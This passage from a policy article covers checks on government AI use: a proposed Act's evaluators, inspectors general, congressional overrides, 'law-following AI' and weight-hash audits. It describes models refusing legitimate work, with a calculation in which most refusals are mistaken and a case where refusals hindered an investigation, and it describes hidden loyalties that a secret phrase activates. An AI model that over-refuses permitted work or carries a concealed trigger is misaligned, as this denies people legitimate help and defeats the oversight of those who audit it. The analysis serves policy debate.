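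Anthropic's argument that other public models could do the same work would also have an uncertain effect under the Act. The bill covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which supports the argument. But it exempts public information only if people can get it "from a source other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot would not count.

The bill has not passed. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor on a revised version that adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The Democrats will have 56 of 100 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and the president could veto any version that passed.

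### Watchdogs and rival suppliers

The Act's evaluators would give judges and legislators evidence that came from neither the company nor the officials restricting it. They would see unredacted records and report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online post about the bill, estimates that the requirement would cover roughly five companies. But the Commerce Department would license the evaluators and could revoke their licences, so they might hesitate to contradict the department about an emergency.

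Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside federal departments and report to Congress. Many can read classified files that outside auditors never see, which makes them particularly useful for checking secret orders. But their investigations often take months, and the president can dismiss inspectors general. President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the required notice. A judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

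Congress can demand documents and testimony. The five senators belonged to the minority party and could only request them, but from January Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas. An administration can resist subpoenas for a long time. In 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, and he did not testify until 2021.

The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override a restriction on a model. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an official's decision by its own vote alone. The president could therefore veto an override, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses. Congress could avoid this by making restrictions expire after a fixed time unless Congress voted to extend them. The president would then need Congress's support to keep a restriction in place, but even a justified restriction would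 lapse if Congress couldn't agree.

Competition between several suppliers protects the public if one model fails or secretly favours somebody. It does much less to restrain the government, which can replace a supplier that objects, as the Pentagon did. It also doesn't help if officials favour some customers. The Center for American Progress points out that under secret rules, officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

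A law that limited military and domestic uses of AI would bind the government whichever supplier it chose. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon wrote that policy and can change it. Congress could put Anthropic's two restrictions into law, with an emergency exception that expired quickly and required a report. Officials could still break such a law in secret, so inspectors would need access to records of how agencies used AI models.

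### Models that refuse, and ways to check them

In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that refuse to break certain basic laws even if their users order them to. Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and a would-be dictator could remove that protection by replacing them with AI. Law-following AI would partly restore it. It is also the only check in the table that can stop an illegal order before it does any harm.

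The difficulty is that almost all orders are lawful. Suppose an agency gives a model a million orders, of which 100 are clearly illegal. The model refuses 99% of the illegal orders and only 0.1% of the lawful ones:

Illegal orders refused = 100 × 0.99 = 99

Lawful orders refused = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of refusals that are correct = 99 / 1,099 ≈ 9%

A commander who found that ten refusals in eleven were mistakes would soon want a model that didn't refuse. The senators' letter gives a real example of refusals hindering legitimate work. While Hugging Face was dealing with the attack by OpenAI's models, it had to use a Chinese model because American ones refused too many requests for help with the investigation.

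One remedy is for the model to pass a doubtful order to a person instead of blocking it. A lawful operation could then continue after a short delay, while an illegal one would still need somebody willing to carry it out. But a user can deceive the model by lying about the circumstances or dividing an illegal task into innocent-looking steps, and whoever controls the training can remove the refusals.

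For that reason, outsiders also need to check how a model was trained. Random testing is unlikely to reveal a loyalty that only a secret phrase activates. The auditing experiment described earlier suggests that auditors need the model's weights and training data. A useful audit of a government model would therefore need auditors who have security clearances and do not report to the officials who use the model.

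Each new version of a model needs its own audit, but a simpler test can show that nobody has altered an approved version. A program turns the model's weights into a short code, called a hash, which will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one weight. Inspectors can compare the hash of the model in use with that of the model they audited. A match doesn't prove that the model is harmless, because the auditors may have missed something. Officials might want to install an unaudited version in an emergency, but a sensible rule would require them to keep using the last approved one until the audit was complete.

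Usage terms are much weaker than either of these checks. A supplier that suspected a breach would have to sue or stop selling. Anthropic's terms were more useful as a warning, because the dispute over them drew public attention to what the Pentagon wanted.

### Would companies overrule voters?

Critics reply that refusals and usage terms let an unelected company overrule an elected government. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. A company has more power when it trains its objections into a model than when it writes them into a contract, because the model can refuse in the middle of an operation.

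Defenders of these checks answer that if a supplier declines to sell, the government can still buy from another. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. The argument is convincing while several companies make comparable models, but much less so if only one can do the job.

They can also say that a model that refuses illegal orders is enforcing decisions elected legislators have already made. This argument works for an order to fire on peaceful protesters, but not where the law is disputed, because a developer that trains its model to follow one interpretation is making policy. Even federal judges disagreed about whether the Pentagon had treated Anthropic lawfully, and nobody should expect a model to settle such questions during a crisis. A developer should therefore limit refusals to clear cases and tell the government about them before the sale, so that commanders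 aren't surprised.

Congress could answer the objection more fully by deciding what government models must refuse to do and having independent inspectors check that every supplier complies. The companies would then carry out a public rule instead of imposing their own. A president whose party controlled Congress might still get the rule weakened, but members would have to vote for the change in public.
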